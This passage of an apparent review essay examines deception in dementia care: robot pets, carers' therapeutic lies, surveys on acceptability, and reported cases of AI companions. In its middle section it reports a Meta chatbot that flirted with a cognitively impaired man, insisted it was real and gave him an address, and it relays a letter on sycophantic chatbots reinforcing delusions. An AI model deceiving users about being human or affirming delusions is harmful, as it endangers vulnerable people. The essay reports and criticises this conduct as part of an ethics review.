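Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, largely agrees with Wright but argues that the way he portrays residents suggests PARO may have worked better than he and the staff thought. This is a fair challenge, because the woman's attachment was a problem for the staff but may also mean she had found something she badly wanted. Putting PARO out of reach made the ward easier to run, but the interviews do not show whether it was better for her.

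The home did not adopt any of the robots because its director decided that none had saved enough work. The staff were not against technology in general, since they already used iPads for record-keeping, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners. The vacuum cleaners did a job the care workers disliked, whereas the other robots took over parts of the work they valued.

### Do robots save labour?

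Governments pay for care robots in large part because they hope to save labour. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) reports that Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Vogt and Koenig (2021) report that Japanese policymakers and business leaders prefer to address the shortage with robots and digital technology. A member of parliament they interviewed in 2006 expected these to prevent any shortage, so that Japan would not need migrant care workers.

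So far, use has fallen well short of that. A 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care facilities, cited in Allison's review, found that only about 10% had introduced any care robots. Even Zenkoukai, a care operator keen on new technology, has made limited use of robots, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (2025). At one of its homes in Tokyo, a doll-sized robot sings pop songs and leads stretching exercises alongside a care worker.

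A companion robot saves labour only if it replaces work that staff would otherwise have done. Suppose a care worker spends five minutes fetching, introducing and cleaning a robot cat, which then occupies a resident for 20 minutes. If the worker would have spent those 20 minutes calming the resident, the robot saves 15 minutes. If the resident would have been sitting alone, the robot adds five minutes to the worker's workload, although the resident may be better off.

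This may explain why the evidence on staff workload is mixed. In Wright's care home, the robots added tasks, and he said that losing even a few minutes an hour affected how staff dealt with residents. But in Inoue and colleagues' trial, staff burden fell more in the homes that used PARO more often, though the trial measured burden with a rating scale, not by recording working time. In Cornwall, some residents kept their robot cats and dogs day and night. Such a pet could save staff a lot of work, though they would still have to clean it, change its batteries and perhaps secretly replace it.

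*What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (World Economic Forum, 2021) summarises studies of Japanese service robots, which suggest that the robots increased some employment opportunities and eased staff turnover in long-term care. These findings do not show that robots replace workers.

If robots do not save labour, spending money on them is hard to justify as a response to staff shortages. Care workers in Wright's study asked why the money could not go on their pay instead. The opinion piece in Gulf Today argues that governments may use robots to avoid raising wages. Wright suspects that using robots on a large scale would require bigger homes and less skilled, lower-paid staff, including migrants who would not need to speak much Japanese. His fieldwork in one home cannot test this prediction.

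### What trials and fieldwork can each show

Trials usually report the effect of "the robot", but residents experience the robot together with whoever brings it, introduces it and reacts when it meows. Of the studies in Wang and colleagues' review that reported whether someone was there to help, nearly all had a helper. A manager who reads such a study and then leaves a robot cat in the lounge without a helper is using a different intervention and should not expect the same results.

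Felding told staff that the robots did not work without someone to facilitate. The staff were visibly disappointed, because a robot that worked without them "was kind of the whole point". But Felding had little chance to see the robots work alone, since staff usually asked her to lock the robots in the office when she left. Redmalm and colleagues found that residents who had "adopted" a robot used it unprompted, while most others did not. In the Australian trial, residents left alone with PARO still showed slightly more pleasure than those receiving usual care. Probably only some people need a carer to enjoy a robot.

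Researchers could test whether a robot's benefit depends on a care worker joining in by randomly assigning residents to a robot or a plush toy, and to sessions in which a care worker either joins in or leaves. If the robot did better than the toy only when the care worker joined in, homes would be wasting money by buying robots without giving staff time to use them. Such a trial should also record what staff say about the robot, which most trials have not done.

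Ethnography can show how a practice works and why staff adopt it, but not how common it is. Redmalm and colleagues say "only a few" workers always told the truth, but they give no count, and their 13 homes were not a random sample of Swedish homes. Interviewees may also have left out lies they were ashamed to tell a researcher about.

These studies also cannot show whether residents do better when staff tell the truth, stay vague or lie, because residents whose carers lie to them may already differ from the others, for example by having more severe dementia. Researchers would find it hard to justify assigning some residents to hear lies, but they could ask some homes to explain at every session that the cat is a robot and others to hand it over without comment, then compare residents' distress and how long they want to keep the cat.

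## What surveys and interviews say is acceptable

Staff in the Swedish homes mostly decided for themselves whether to correct a resident, stay vague or lie. Researchers have asked people with dementia, relatives, professionals and members of the public what they think of such lies, and in a few studies they have asked about companion robots. Nearly everyone who answers is well enough to fill in a questionnaire or hold a conversation, unlike many of the residents who believe that a robot cat is alive.

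### People with memory problems

Day, James and colleagues (2011), in *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, interviewed people with dementia individually, then again to develop the theory emerging from their answers. The interviewees accepted lies told in their best interest. Whether a lie was in someone's best interest depended partly on whether the person was aware of it and why the carer told it.

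*Telling ‘a good’ or ‘white lie’*, by Casey, Lynch and colleagues, reports similar views from three focus groups on the island of Ireland. The 14 participants had memory problems, lived in the community and were recruited through dementia organisations. Those with and without a diagnosis gave similar answers. Some began by rejecting all lies and then made an exception for bereavement. One participant asked what good it does to make a woman suffer by telling her again that her husband is dead when she will only forget. The participants thought sparing someone distress was the only good reason to lie, and they preferred changing the subject or distracting the person.

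Participants were strictest about lies that the person was likely to recognise, which they thought were never acceptable. The stage of dementia mattered to them mainly for this reason, and one participant wanted to hear about any death "because I'm at that stage", meaning still able to take it in. By this rule, it is risky to tell a resident that a robot cat is alive, because she may realise the next day that it is not.

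Some participants also feared that lies would damage their trust in carers. The idea that people might lie to them made them feel more vulnerable and more likely to lose control over their lives.

One published exchange shows how an interviewer can nudge someone towards accepting lies. A participant said "I don't believe in lying" and then "Leave the person happy". The interviewer asked whether a lie was acceptable if it made the person happy, and the participant replied that it was "worth anything". The participant may already have held that view, but the interviewer made the connection between happiness and lying.

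### Unpaid carers

Casey and colleagues held three more focus groups with 18 unpaid carers, who disagreed more sharply. One had "no qualms about telling a massive whopper" if it kept the person in a good mood. Another was unhappy about leading someone "further into the fog". A third had told their mother that her husband was dead, and she had grieved as if for the first time. When she next asked for him, the carer went along with her.

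The truth does not always have this effect. Another carer was at first reluctant to tell their mother that people she asked about had died, but the mother now accepted it and sometimes remarked that she must have forgotten. Carers who decide early on to lie may never find out that the truth has become easier to hear. Casey and colleagues add that a well-meant lie may serve the carer's need to manage stress more than the needs of the person with dementia.

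The Institute of Public Health in Ireland's *Should I lie?* (2016) reports that the same project included an online survey of 47 professionals, among them doctors, nurses and social workers. The professionals accepted lies that protect the person's "personhood", but their codes of conduct require honesty, and lying could put their registration at risk. The researchers drew up five questions for carers to consider before lying, including whether the family would want it. The list leaves out whether the person with dementia ever said what she wanted, although the researchers advise carers to learn her preferences.

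### How many professionals lie, and why

In a 2006 British survey of 112 care-home staff, which Redmalm and colleagues cite, 93.3% saw advantages in lying to people with dementia and only 1.8% (two people) claimed that they never lied.

Some doctors also say they lie to patients. Culley, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Therapeutic lying in dementia care*, sent a questionnaire to 76 psychiatrists in north-east England, and 29 replied. Twenty of them (69%) had lied to someone who lacked capacity because they judged it to be in the person's best interests, and 19 had approved of carers doing so. Psychiatrists who are comfortable with lying may have been more willing to reply, but even if none of the other 56 had ever lied, the 20 would make up about a quarter of those asked. Grossi and Cantone (2016), in *Should we tell lies to people with dementia in their best interest?*, found that most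 of the Italian and English doctors they surveyed lied to some degree.

Cantone, Attena and Pelullo (2019), in *Lying to patients with dementia*, surveyed nurses in care homes and hospitals in Campania, Italy. They asked 106 nurses whether it is ethically acceptable to lie to patients with dementia, and another 106 whether they had ever done so. In the first group, 12.3% said it was never acceptable, and in the second, 10.4% said they had never lied. Because the two groups were different people, the survey cannot show whether any individual nurse acts according to their beliefs, though the similar figures may suggest that nurses generally do.

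The nurses' answers also depended on the reason for the lie. Only 6.7% of the first group and 3.8% of the second opposed lying to prevent or reduce aggression, but 44.6% and 51.0% opposed lying to avoid wasting time on explanations. So about half of the nurses did not rule out lying to save time, a reason that the people in the Irish focus groups would not have accepted.

*Therapeutic lying* surveyed speech and language therapists in Brazil. Most had told such lies, and they considered the practice relatively ethical. Their reasons included calming an agitated patient and sparing someone the stress of memory loss, but also getting patients to take part in therapy, dealing with a refusal to eat or take medication, and stopping patients from leaving the building. Lying to get someone to swallow a pill she has refused overrides her refusal, even if the therapist is right that she needs it. People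 with dementia who accept comforting lies have not agreed to lies of this kind.

These surveys show that most professionals who answer have lied at some point, but most of the questions do not measure how often. A nurse who lied once in 20 years counts the same as one who lies on every shift. Staff may also misjudge their own honesty. Casey and colleagues describe a training programme after which clinicians realised that they lied more often than they had thought. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* raises a similar problem with an earlier four-year study of family carers, which relied on the carers' own perceptions of what they had said or done.

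### Would people accept it for themselves?

In the largest of these surveys, *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed responses from 825 members of an Oregon panel who regularly complete online surveys about health and technology. They were aged 25 to 88, and 60% were over 64. In June 2020 the researchers showed them pictures of two talking companions, ElliQ and GenieConnect, and asked how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main supporter "letting you believe that an artificial companion is a real human".

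| Answer | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Overall, 69.3% were uncomfortable. Women were less comfortable than men, and older people were slightly less comfortable than younger ones after Berridge and colleagues adjusted for other differences. The 201 people who reported memory problems were no more or less comfortable than the rest, and the same was true of people who had a parent with dementia.

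Berridge's question gave no reason for the deception, whereas the Irish focus groups accepted some lies because they spared people distress. Some of the 69% might have answered differently if the question had described them as frightened at night and calmed by the voice. The question was also about a machine that passes for a human, so the result does not apply to robot cats.

The panel was 95% white, and 42% had at least a master's degree. An unusually high share, 84%, were highly confident in using computers. These confident users had about twice the odds of giving a more comfortable answer. The general public might therefore be even less comfortable than the panel, although the panel's other differences from the public could shift the result either way.

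Of the respondents, 315 added comments. The most common concern was privacy, which 45 people raised. Thirty-two wrote that machines cannot or should not replace human contact. One called the companions "the illusion of intimacy without actual intimacy". Several said they could not predict how they would feel if they had dementia, or that it would depend on factors such as whether they could still talk. Another 16 expected to have no opinion or not to care once they had dementia.

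Most of the panel (68.7%) also doubted that a talking companion would make them feel less lonely. People who have used a robot may judge it differently. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, researchers interviewed older adults who had spent time with the humanoid robot Pepper. Nine wanted to use it daily, four weekly and one not at all. People who agree to try a robot are probably already keener on robots, so this doesn't show that the Oregon panel was wrong.

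The same person can give conflicting evidence. Four of the Pepper users said they would miss the robot, but two of the four had scored low on the researchers' measure of attachment to it.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a study in which 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka gave their views on a companion robot that uses a language model. Participants valued the potential companionship but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact.

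### What staff and relatives think of robots

Care staff disagree about how far to go along with the idea that a robot is a living creature. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes to identify their ethical intuitions, meaning moral judgements not derived from a theory. Interviewees saw the robots as a way to ease residents' isolation and were concerned with the autonomy of both residents and staff, but they disagreed about attributing human qualities to the robots. Their intuitions did not always match the arguments in the philosophical literature. This mismatch doesn't show whether the staff or the philosophers are right, since staff know the residents but also benefit when a robot keeps someone occupied.

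For *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025), Wangmo, Tian and colleagues interviewed 67 people in Switzerland: 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professionals. For the part on robots, the interviewers showed them a video of Pepper. Some carers feared that older people would withdraw from others if they formed a relationship with a machine. One professional described such a relationship as one "at the push of a button".

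Another professional would have been glad to send her mother, who had dementia, a Pepper robot that spoke in the daughter's own voice. Her mother's carers had phoned her at work while her mother was raging, but she could not leave and no other relative was available. Her answer is evidence of how desperate such a moment can be. It does not show that her mother would have accepted the imitation, or that the daughter would want the same done to her. Wangmo and colleagues count deception among the "ethical blind spots" in their interviews, meaning risks to which participants were not sensitive enough.

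Younger adults also seem fairly comfortable with robots for older relatives. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, only 20 of 67 participants raised any ethical concern when asked an open question. The most common concerns were reduced human contact and deception. Participants often raised a concern and then set it aside if the robot soothed or stimulated their relative. The question did not mention deception, so those who said nothing about it may not have thought of it.

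### Answering for a later self

Together, the surveys suggest that people accept things for others that they would refuse for themselves. Casey and colleagues noticed this in their focus groups, where people with memory problems wanted to be told the truth themselves but accepted lying to people with more advanced dementia. They suggest this may be "othering", in which people distance themselves from a condition that frightens them.

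A kinder explanation is that the participants may have been applying one rule to everyone, that a lie is acceptable only when the person will not notice it, and they themselves would still notice. If so, they should accept being deceived once they could no longer notice, whereas othering predicts that they would still object. Respondents to the Oregon survey were asked nearly this question, and most were still uncomfortable, which is some evidence for othering. But they came from a different country and were not told that the deception would relieve any distress.

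Their discomfort may also be a poor guide to what would comfort them later. A healthy woman who imagines being fooled pictures the humiliation of finding out, but with severe dementia she may never find out. She may enjoy the companion she would have refused, as Viviane seemed to enjoy the robot cat in her bed. She may also find it frightening in ways she could not have imagined, like the Swedish resident who feared that her cat was hungry. Surveys can't settle the moral question of whether her earlier wishes should bind her carers.

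People with advanced dementia are almost absent from this evidence. Day's participants could manage two interviews, Casey's could follow a group discussion of about an hour, and the Oregon respondents did not have dementia. When people can no longer answer questions, researchers have to rely on behaviour, such as whether someone reaches for the robot or pushes it away. This can show whether the person likes the robot, but not whether they would mind having been misled.

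A better study would ask people in the early stages of dementia how they would feel about a robot cat or a talking companion, then record how they respond if they later receive one. None of these studies did this. Berridge's panel could be a starting point, since its members complete surveys every quarter and some will eventually develop dementia. Researchers could then compare what each person said she would want with how she behaves, without relying on one group to speak for another.

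## Reported cases outside research

Berridge's respondents had to imagine a companion that let them believe it was human, but companies have already offered talking companions to people who may not understand what these products are. Three cases are documented well enough to compare.

| | Big sis Billie | Pet avatar | ElliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Meta | GeriJoy, later CareCoach | Intuition Robotics |
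| Intended users | Users of Meta's apps aged 13 and over | People with cognitive impairment | Older people living alone |
| Source of the words | A language model | Hidden human technicians | A language model |
| Who was watching | Nobody, as far as is known | Technicians, day and night | Carers, if the user permits it |
| Main evidence | Chat transcript and family's account | Developer's talk, staff interviews, press reports | The company's own documents |

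### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the concentration to work in a professional kitchen, or even to cook at home. Outside the family, he socialised mostly on Facebook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

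Wongbandue had also exchanged messages with Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot with the persona of an older sister. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed what happened for Reuters from the chat transcript and interviews with the family. Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the whole exchange was about a thousand words long. At first he addressed Billie as his sister and invited her to visit the United States. The chatbot flirted with him. His replies were often garbled, and he mentioned that he had had a stroke and was confused.

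The chatbot declared feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested they wait and meet first, so it offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. When he said he could visit instead, it told him it lived 20 minutes away and could leave the door unlocked. He asked several times whether Billie was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied. It then gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

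The chat had a notice at the top that AI had generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type beneath the name, but the profile picture had a blue tick next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. A confused user could easily take the tick as proof that Billie was a real woman.

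On 25 March 2025 Wongbandue, then 76, packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York, where he had not lived for decades. He would not tell Linda who the friend was, and she feared that someone was luring him there to rob him. To stop him from going, she put their daughter Julie on the phone, took him to the hardware store, got him talking to the neighbours and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who told Linda that they could not stop Wongbandue from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking device in his jacket.

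He set off at 8.45 pm, jogging towards the station. About half an hour later he fell near a university car park and injured his head and neck. He was not breathing when the ambulance arrived, and he died on 28 March after three days on life support. The family found the chat on his phone the day after the fall. Linda did not know what an AI was until Julie told her.

Julie believes that her father would probably not have gone if the chatbot had not told him it was real. This is plausible because he had doubts and kept asking, but it is not certain, since people with cognitive impairment can hear the truth and not act on it, as Dora did with her robot cat. A truthful answer would at least have reached Wongbandue while he was wondering, whereas the notice had already scrolled out of sight. A commentator in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies*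 doubts that a one-line disclaimer is enough. Most users probably know that they are talking to a machine and want the company anyway, but a few, like Wongbandue, will misunderstand what it is.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users that they were real people. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner", the celebrity whose likeness it had used for an earlier version. Horwitz also saw Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, and found no restriction on claiming to be a real person or on proposing to meet. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules, according to a second Reuters article, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Billie's replies were therefore within the rules, but nobody has shown that anyone at Meta intended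 a chatbot to give out an address.

After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic conversations with children but kept those that allowed romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie still flirted with a Reuters reporter and suggested a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

The political response was mostly about children. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into whether Meta's AI products harm children, his office announced in *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025). According to Dawn (2025), he also asked for the company's risk reports on in-person meetings, which could cover cases like Wongbandue's. His office reported in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had turned down an invitation to testify. In a letter to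 Meta, Senator Schatz's office (2025) cited the report of Wongbandue's death and asked how long users under 18 should spend with chatbots.

Meta's later changes also concerned teenagers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had announced controls that let parents block AI characters and see what their children discuss with them. These controls would not have helped Linda, because her husband was an adult. The Decoder reported that Meta had not released an updated version of its rules. New York's law on AI companions covers adults, but Wongbandue lived in New Jersey. The law has been in force since November 2025, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

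Wongbandue's family does not appear to have sued Meta, though families have sued over other deaths, including that of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had used a Character.AI chatbot. A lawsuit might have forced Meta to disclose how many other users received such invitations, which nobody outside the company knows.

Without that number, the case cannot show how common this harm is. It does show that the harm is possible and how it happened, because the transcript records the false claim and the invitation, and the family saw what Wongbandue did next. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, lists his death as incident 1180, with one report attached. News outlets are also more likely to report deaths than milder outcomes. A confused man who waited all evening for Billie and went to bed disappointed would not make the news, and neither would one who enjoyed the flirting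 and came to no harm. Chance also played a part, since Wongbandue could have reached New York safely and found nobody at the address.

### A talking pet with people behind it

GeriJoy (later CareCoach) designed its companion, an animated dog or cat on a tablet, for people with cognitive impairment. It costs about $400 a month. Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults*, explain that a technician in Latin America or the Philippines watches and listens through the tablet and types replies, which software turns into speech. Technicians work in shifts and can read a summary of earlier events, so the user always seems to meet the same pet. The pet reminds users to take their medicine, plays music, shows family photographs and tells users "I love you".

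The service's technicians can notice a fall or a negligent home aide. Two staff members at a health care organisation told Portacolone that the pet helped clients with bills and appointments and calmed them at night, so that they didn't ring their children. One client called it "like a nagging wife", but he kept it when staff offered to take it away. A manager in Boston told a newspaper that it had saved $150,000 in emergency room visits, but the figure doesn't come from a trial.

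Users learned little about the technicians. The pet introduced itself as "an avatar powered by a team of professionals", and a sticker on the tablet mentioned audio and video streaming. Neither made it clear that a person was watching through the tablet. At a 2018 seminar, Portacolone asked the developer who was responsible for telling users. He replied that the disclosure was vague "slightly on purpose", that carers could decide how to explain it, and that this was "a grey area".

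One staff member said the staff did not dwell on the technology because most clients didn't understand it. She wondered whether it mattered to a cognitively impaired person if a human or a computer was answering. It could matter a good deal, because a woman who would undress in front of a cartoon dog might not undress in front of a stranger.

Portacolone and colleagues retell a *Wired* article about a widower with cognitive impairment, a former technologist who lived alone in the countryside. His daughter gave him a German shepherd avatar, which he named Pony, without explaining how it worked. She worried that she was tricking or infantilising him. He told Pony more and more about his life and stroked its paws on the screen. When Pony said it loved him, he told his daughter, "She does! She thinks I'm real good!"

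Portacolone and colleagues identify three possible deceptions here: the user may not know that people control the pet, may believe that the pet loves him, and may think it is a real animal. They are least sure of the third, because some users may enjoy blurring the line between a real pet and a pretend one. The second is also complicated, because a technician, unlike a language model, could be fond of a client. But the company trains technicians to create a sense of intimacy, and the client does not know who they are.

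Wongbandue thought a machine was a person, and Pony's owner may have thought a team of people was one dog. A label that says "this is not a human" would have helped Wongbandue but misled Pony's owner, because there were people behind Pony.

The pet can also monitor users when they think it isn't, because the tablet can still switch on its sensors after they put it to sleep. Portacolone and colleagues warn that a technician could use a client's trust to draw out financial details. The company ran criminal background checks on technicians, and the paper reports no case of such abuse. The risk is therefore a reasonable concern about the design, whereas Wongbandue was actually harmed.

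Portacolone and colleagues compare the company's approach to consent with that of a research team, which follows guidelines on obtaining assent from people with cognitive impairment and reminding them that they are in a study. The company could leave these tasks to care providers and families, who have little training in obtaining consent and may want peace of mind for themselves. Portacolone and colleagues fear that some users would have refused the pet when they were healthy, though they accept that a person's preferences may change with the impairment.

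Whether the pet leaves people more isolated depends partly on whether the technician counts as company. If so, a lonely man has someone to talk to at three in the morning, though he doesn't know he is talking to a person. Otherwise, the tablet may replace visits and phone calls from people who know the user. Portacolone and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether to see the pet or the technician on the screen. That would remove the main deception and keep the service, although some people might like it less. They also note that the company earns money by keeping users attached, and that losing the pet when the family can no longer pay could be devastating.

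The authors conclude that these problems outweigh the benefits. They recommend that companions for people with cognitive impairment look like robots and not simulate affection. Making PARO look like a robot would not have helped Max, the hospital patient who thought it liked him, but removing its simulated affection might have.

The paper's evidence comes from the seminar, the two staff interviews and press reports. It includes no interviews with people who used the pet, so it is much stronger on what the company failed to explain than on how users felt about the pet or whether they became more isolated.

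### ElliQ and its code of ethics

ElliQ, a talking robot from Intuition Robotics, looks like a desk lamp with a touchscreen beside it. It runs on language models and can start conversations itself. New York State began a pilot in 2022, and Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for the robot in 2026. The company designed it for isolated older people living alone, not for people with dementia, but some users will develop dementia while they have it.

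*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the Hastings Center for Bioethics, examines three documents from ElliQ's maker: its public code of ethics, an article by its chief executive, Dor Skuler, and an internal description of ElliQ's character. The code began in 2016 as a set of principles for a product that did not yet exist, and the company revised it as problems came up.

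To prevent overdependence, the code limits how often ElliQ approaches the user each day. It also requires the robot to encourage contact with other people, for example by suggesting a call to a friend. Berlinger and colleagues consider it wrong to put use of the companion ahead of contact with people. This differs from Meta's approach, as two people told Horwitz that Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. But as worded, ElliQ's limit applies only to conversations that the robot starts, so a user who starts them herself could talk to it all day without reaching the limit.

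The code also forbids ElliQ to present itself as human and says it should remind users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. Skuler wrote that making a machine pass for a person in conversation was "the wrong goal", and the team gave ElliQ no face. It does have a name, a voice and a friendly personality, and the paper refers to the robot as "she". Berlinger and colleagues defend this as limiting human likeness without rejecting it. Users may still come to believe that ElliQ cares about them.

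Some of the rules deal with problems that the pet avatar's developer left to others. Under the code, a relative who pays for ElliQ may learn what the user tells it only with the user's explicit permission. If a carer suggests a goal, such as more exercise, ElliQ must get the user's agreement before promoting it. The robot cannot manage the user's money, even if she asks it to.

These documents show what the company intended, but not how ElliQ behaves in users' homes. The paper contains no transcripts and no counts of how often ElliQ corrected someone who took it for a person. Two of its seven authors, Skuler and a product lead, work for the company, and two authors helped write the documents. The paper can therefore explain why the team made its choices, but it isn't an independent test of them. In Billie's case, Horwitz could compare Meta's rules with what the chatbot did in the transcript.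 Intuition Robotics could allow a similar check by publishing how often users ask whether ElliQ is a person, and what it answers.

The company also cannot keep some of the code's promises to users with dementia. Under the code, users will "always be aware" that they are talking to an AI, and the company will make sure they truly understand what they consent to. A woman who forgets the reminder ten minutes later is not always aware, even if the robot never deceives her. None of the code's six principles covers a user who loses the ability to understand. The company would need a rule for this, such as involving someone the user named in advance.

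### Could chatbots worsen psychosis in Alzheimer's disease?

Wongbandue's false belief came from the chatbot, but language models might also strengthen false beliefs that begin with the user. Tang (2026) raises this possibility in a letter to a medical ethics journal, *Do AI chatbots used for Alzheimer's disease patients risk worsening psychosis?* Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that usually involves delusions or hallucinations, is a common symptom of Alzheimer's disease.

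Tang proposes a feedback loop in which a chatbot that tends to agree with its user strengthens a delusion, the user comes back with a firmer version of it, and the chatbot agrees again. For example, a woman with early Alzheimer's might suspect that her home aide is stealing from her. Her daughter might help her look for the missing purse, while a sycophantic chatbot might sympathise and ask what else has disappeared. After a week of this, she might refuse to let the aide in.

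Tang considers the objection that doctors have seen such psychosis mainly in adolescents, and that people with advanced Alzheimer's are unlikely to hold long conversations with a chatbot. Tang answers that cognitively impaired older people must be even more vulnerable than adolescents, and that most use probably happens in the early stages of the disease, when a chatbot could set off psychosis.

The first answer is a guess, because immaturity and memory loss may not make people vulnerable in the same way. The second is stronger, and fits Meng's interviews with people who used such programs for company. The people affected are also older than the objection suggests, since several widely reported cases of delusions involving chatbots concerned adults in their thirties and forties.

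The letter's figures come from a survey of about 21,000 Americans, in which daily AI users aged 45 to 64 had 50% greater odds of reporting at least moderate depression. This is only indirect evidence on the question, because the figures concern depression rather than psychosis and most people with dementia are older than 64. People who are already depressed may also turn to AI more often.

Tang describes no patient with dementia whose psychosis began or worsened after using a chatbot, and no such case seems to have appeared in the medical literature, though the harm is plausible. A convincing case report would be hard to write because delusions in dementia can come and go without any chatbot. The doctor would need to know what the patient believed beforehand, read the conversations, and see whether the belief eased after the patient stopped using the chatbot. The doctor would also have to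 know that the patient was using one, and Wongbandue's family learned about Billie only after his fall.

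## The nursing-ethics argument about lying to people with dementia

Tang fears that chatbots will go along with people's delusions. Human carers do this too, sometimes by lying.

Nurses and philosophers disagree about when carers may lie, partly because they mean different things by the word. Between 2014 and 2016 the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, ran an inquiry into truth and lying in dementia care, with a panel of 21 that included two people with dementia and two family carers. The inquiry's report, *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016), uses "lie" only for a blatant untruth that the carer initiates. Wang and colleagues quote a wider definition of deception, which covers anything a carer does, says or leaves unsaid to mislead. A nurse who changes the subject when a widow asks for her husband has not lied in the panel's sense, but she may have deceived the widow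 under the wider definition.

### Against lying

Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong. Few writers on dementia go that far, but many share his concern with respecting the person. Lying to a woman about her own life treats her as a problem to manage. Lorey (2019), in *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?*, adds that people can escape a deception only if they can detect it. Dementia takes away that ability, so Lorey finds it more troubling to lie to someone with dementia than to someone without.

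The Dutch philosopher Maartje Schermer argues that most of the reasons against lying still hold in dementia, depending on what the person can still do. But someone who can no longer tell true from false may also lose the ability to be lied to. In late dementia, a comforting falsehood is therefore either especially wrong, because the person is defenceless, or hardly a lie at all. Many residents have not reached that stage and can still ask where their husband is and understand the answer.

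Respect can also mean letting people with dementia be sad. The Mental Health Foundation's panel preferred the term "wellbeing" to "happiness" because doubt, grief and disagreement are part of adult life, and carers who shield a person from all of them deny her some dignity.

A lie may also hide the cause of a person's distress. The panel heard about a care home resident who refused to get up most mornings and heard the voices of gangsters. Staff wanted her detained under mental health law. Her family then explained that young drug dealers in the flat above had once burned her out of her home. Staff had been standing in a group outside her room to discuss how to handle her, much as the gang might have done. After they began going in one at a time, the voices faded and she came off her medication. Telling her that the police had arrested the gang might have calmed her but would have left the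 cause in place.

Schermer also warns, in a passage that Lorey quotes, that lying "can severely damage trust and so undermine the care relationship". It can even damage the trust of people who were not lied to, since a visitor who hears a nurse deceive a resident may wonder whether the nurse lies to visitors too.

How much a lie damages trust depends on whether anyone notices it. A resident may see through a lie on a better day, or hear from one carer that her mother is at work and from another that her mother has died. But insisting on the truth can also damage trust. In one of the panel's examples, a woman wrongly accuses her daughter of taking her shoes. If the daughter defends herself, they argue, but if she finds the shoes and apologises, her mother forgives her and relaxes.

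Another objection is that lies told for comfort turn into a way of controlling people. MDS's *Menschen mit Demenz* (2019), a position paper from the medical advisory service of Germany's health insurers, gives the example of a carer who gets Mr Müller out of bed by telling him that his son is about to visit. Mr Müller may later realise that the son he was looking forward to seeing is not coming.

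Some evidence for this worry comes from researchers who support therapeutic lying. For *Key Dimensions of Therapeutic Lies in Dementia Care* (2019), Mills, Jackman and the psychologist Ian James asked 17 clinicians to describe lies they had seen care-home staff tell. Ten trainee psychologists then sorted the 45 examples into groups. The clinicians thought that 96% of the intentions behind the lies were in the resident's best interests, and that no carer had lied for their own benefit. Yet nine of the 45 lies were grouped as "fobbing off", in which staff used false information or promises to shut down a request, such as a request to use the telephone. The researchers conclude that these lies benefited people other than the resident.

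The two findings are hard to reconcile. The clinicians may have judged their colleagues' motives generously. Mills and Jackman also acknowledge that some clinicians may have left out examples of poor practice, so the true share of self-serving lies may be higher.

### For lying

The most common argument for lying, which came up in the Irish focus groups, is that the truth can cause the same grief many times. A widow who cannot retain the news of her husband's death feels the shock but never reaches the acceptance that normally follows. Alzheimers NZ's *When someone asks for mum* says this causes fresh grief "over and over again". It also reports that many practitioners hate lying, and treats their discomfort as a sign that they care about doing right.

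The argument is weaker for people who remember some of what they are told, like the carer's mother in the same study who came to accept that her relatives had died. How a carer tells the truth also matters. Kirtley and Williamson describe a care-home resident they call Nora, who kept searching for her dead husband, John. Staff took her to her room, went through photographs of his life with her, told her about his funeral and stayed while she grieved. She also felt some relief, because she could stop looking for him. The panel accepts that this will not work for everyone. It also takes time, and a nurse with two minutes in a corridor may only be able to break the news badly.

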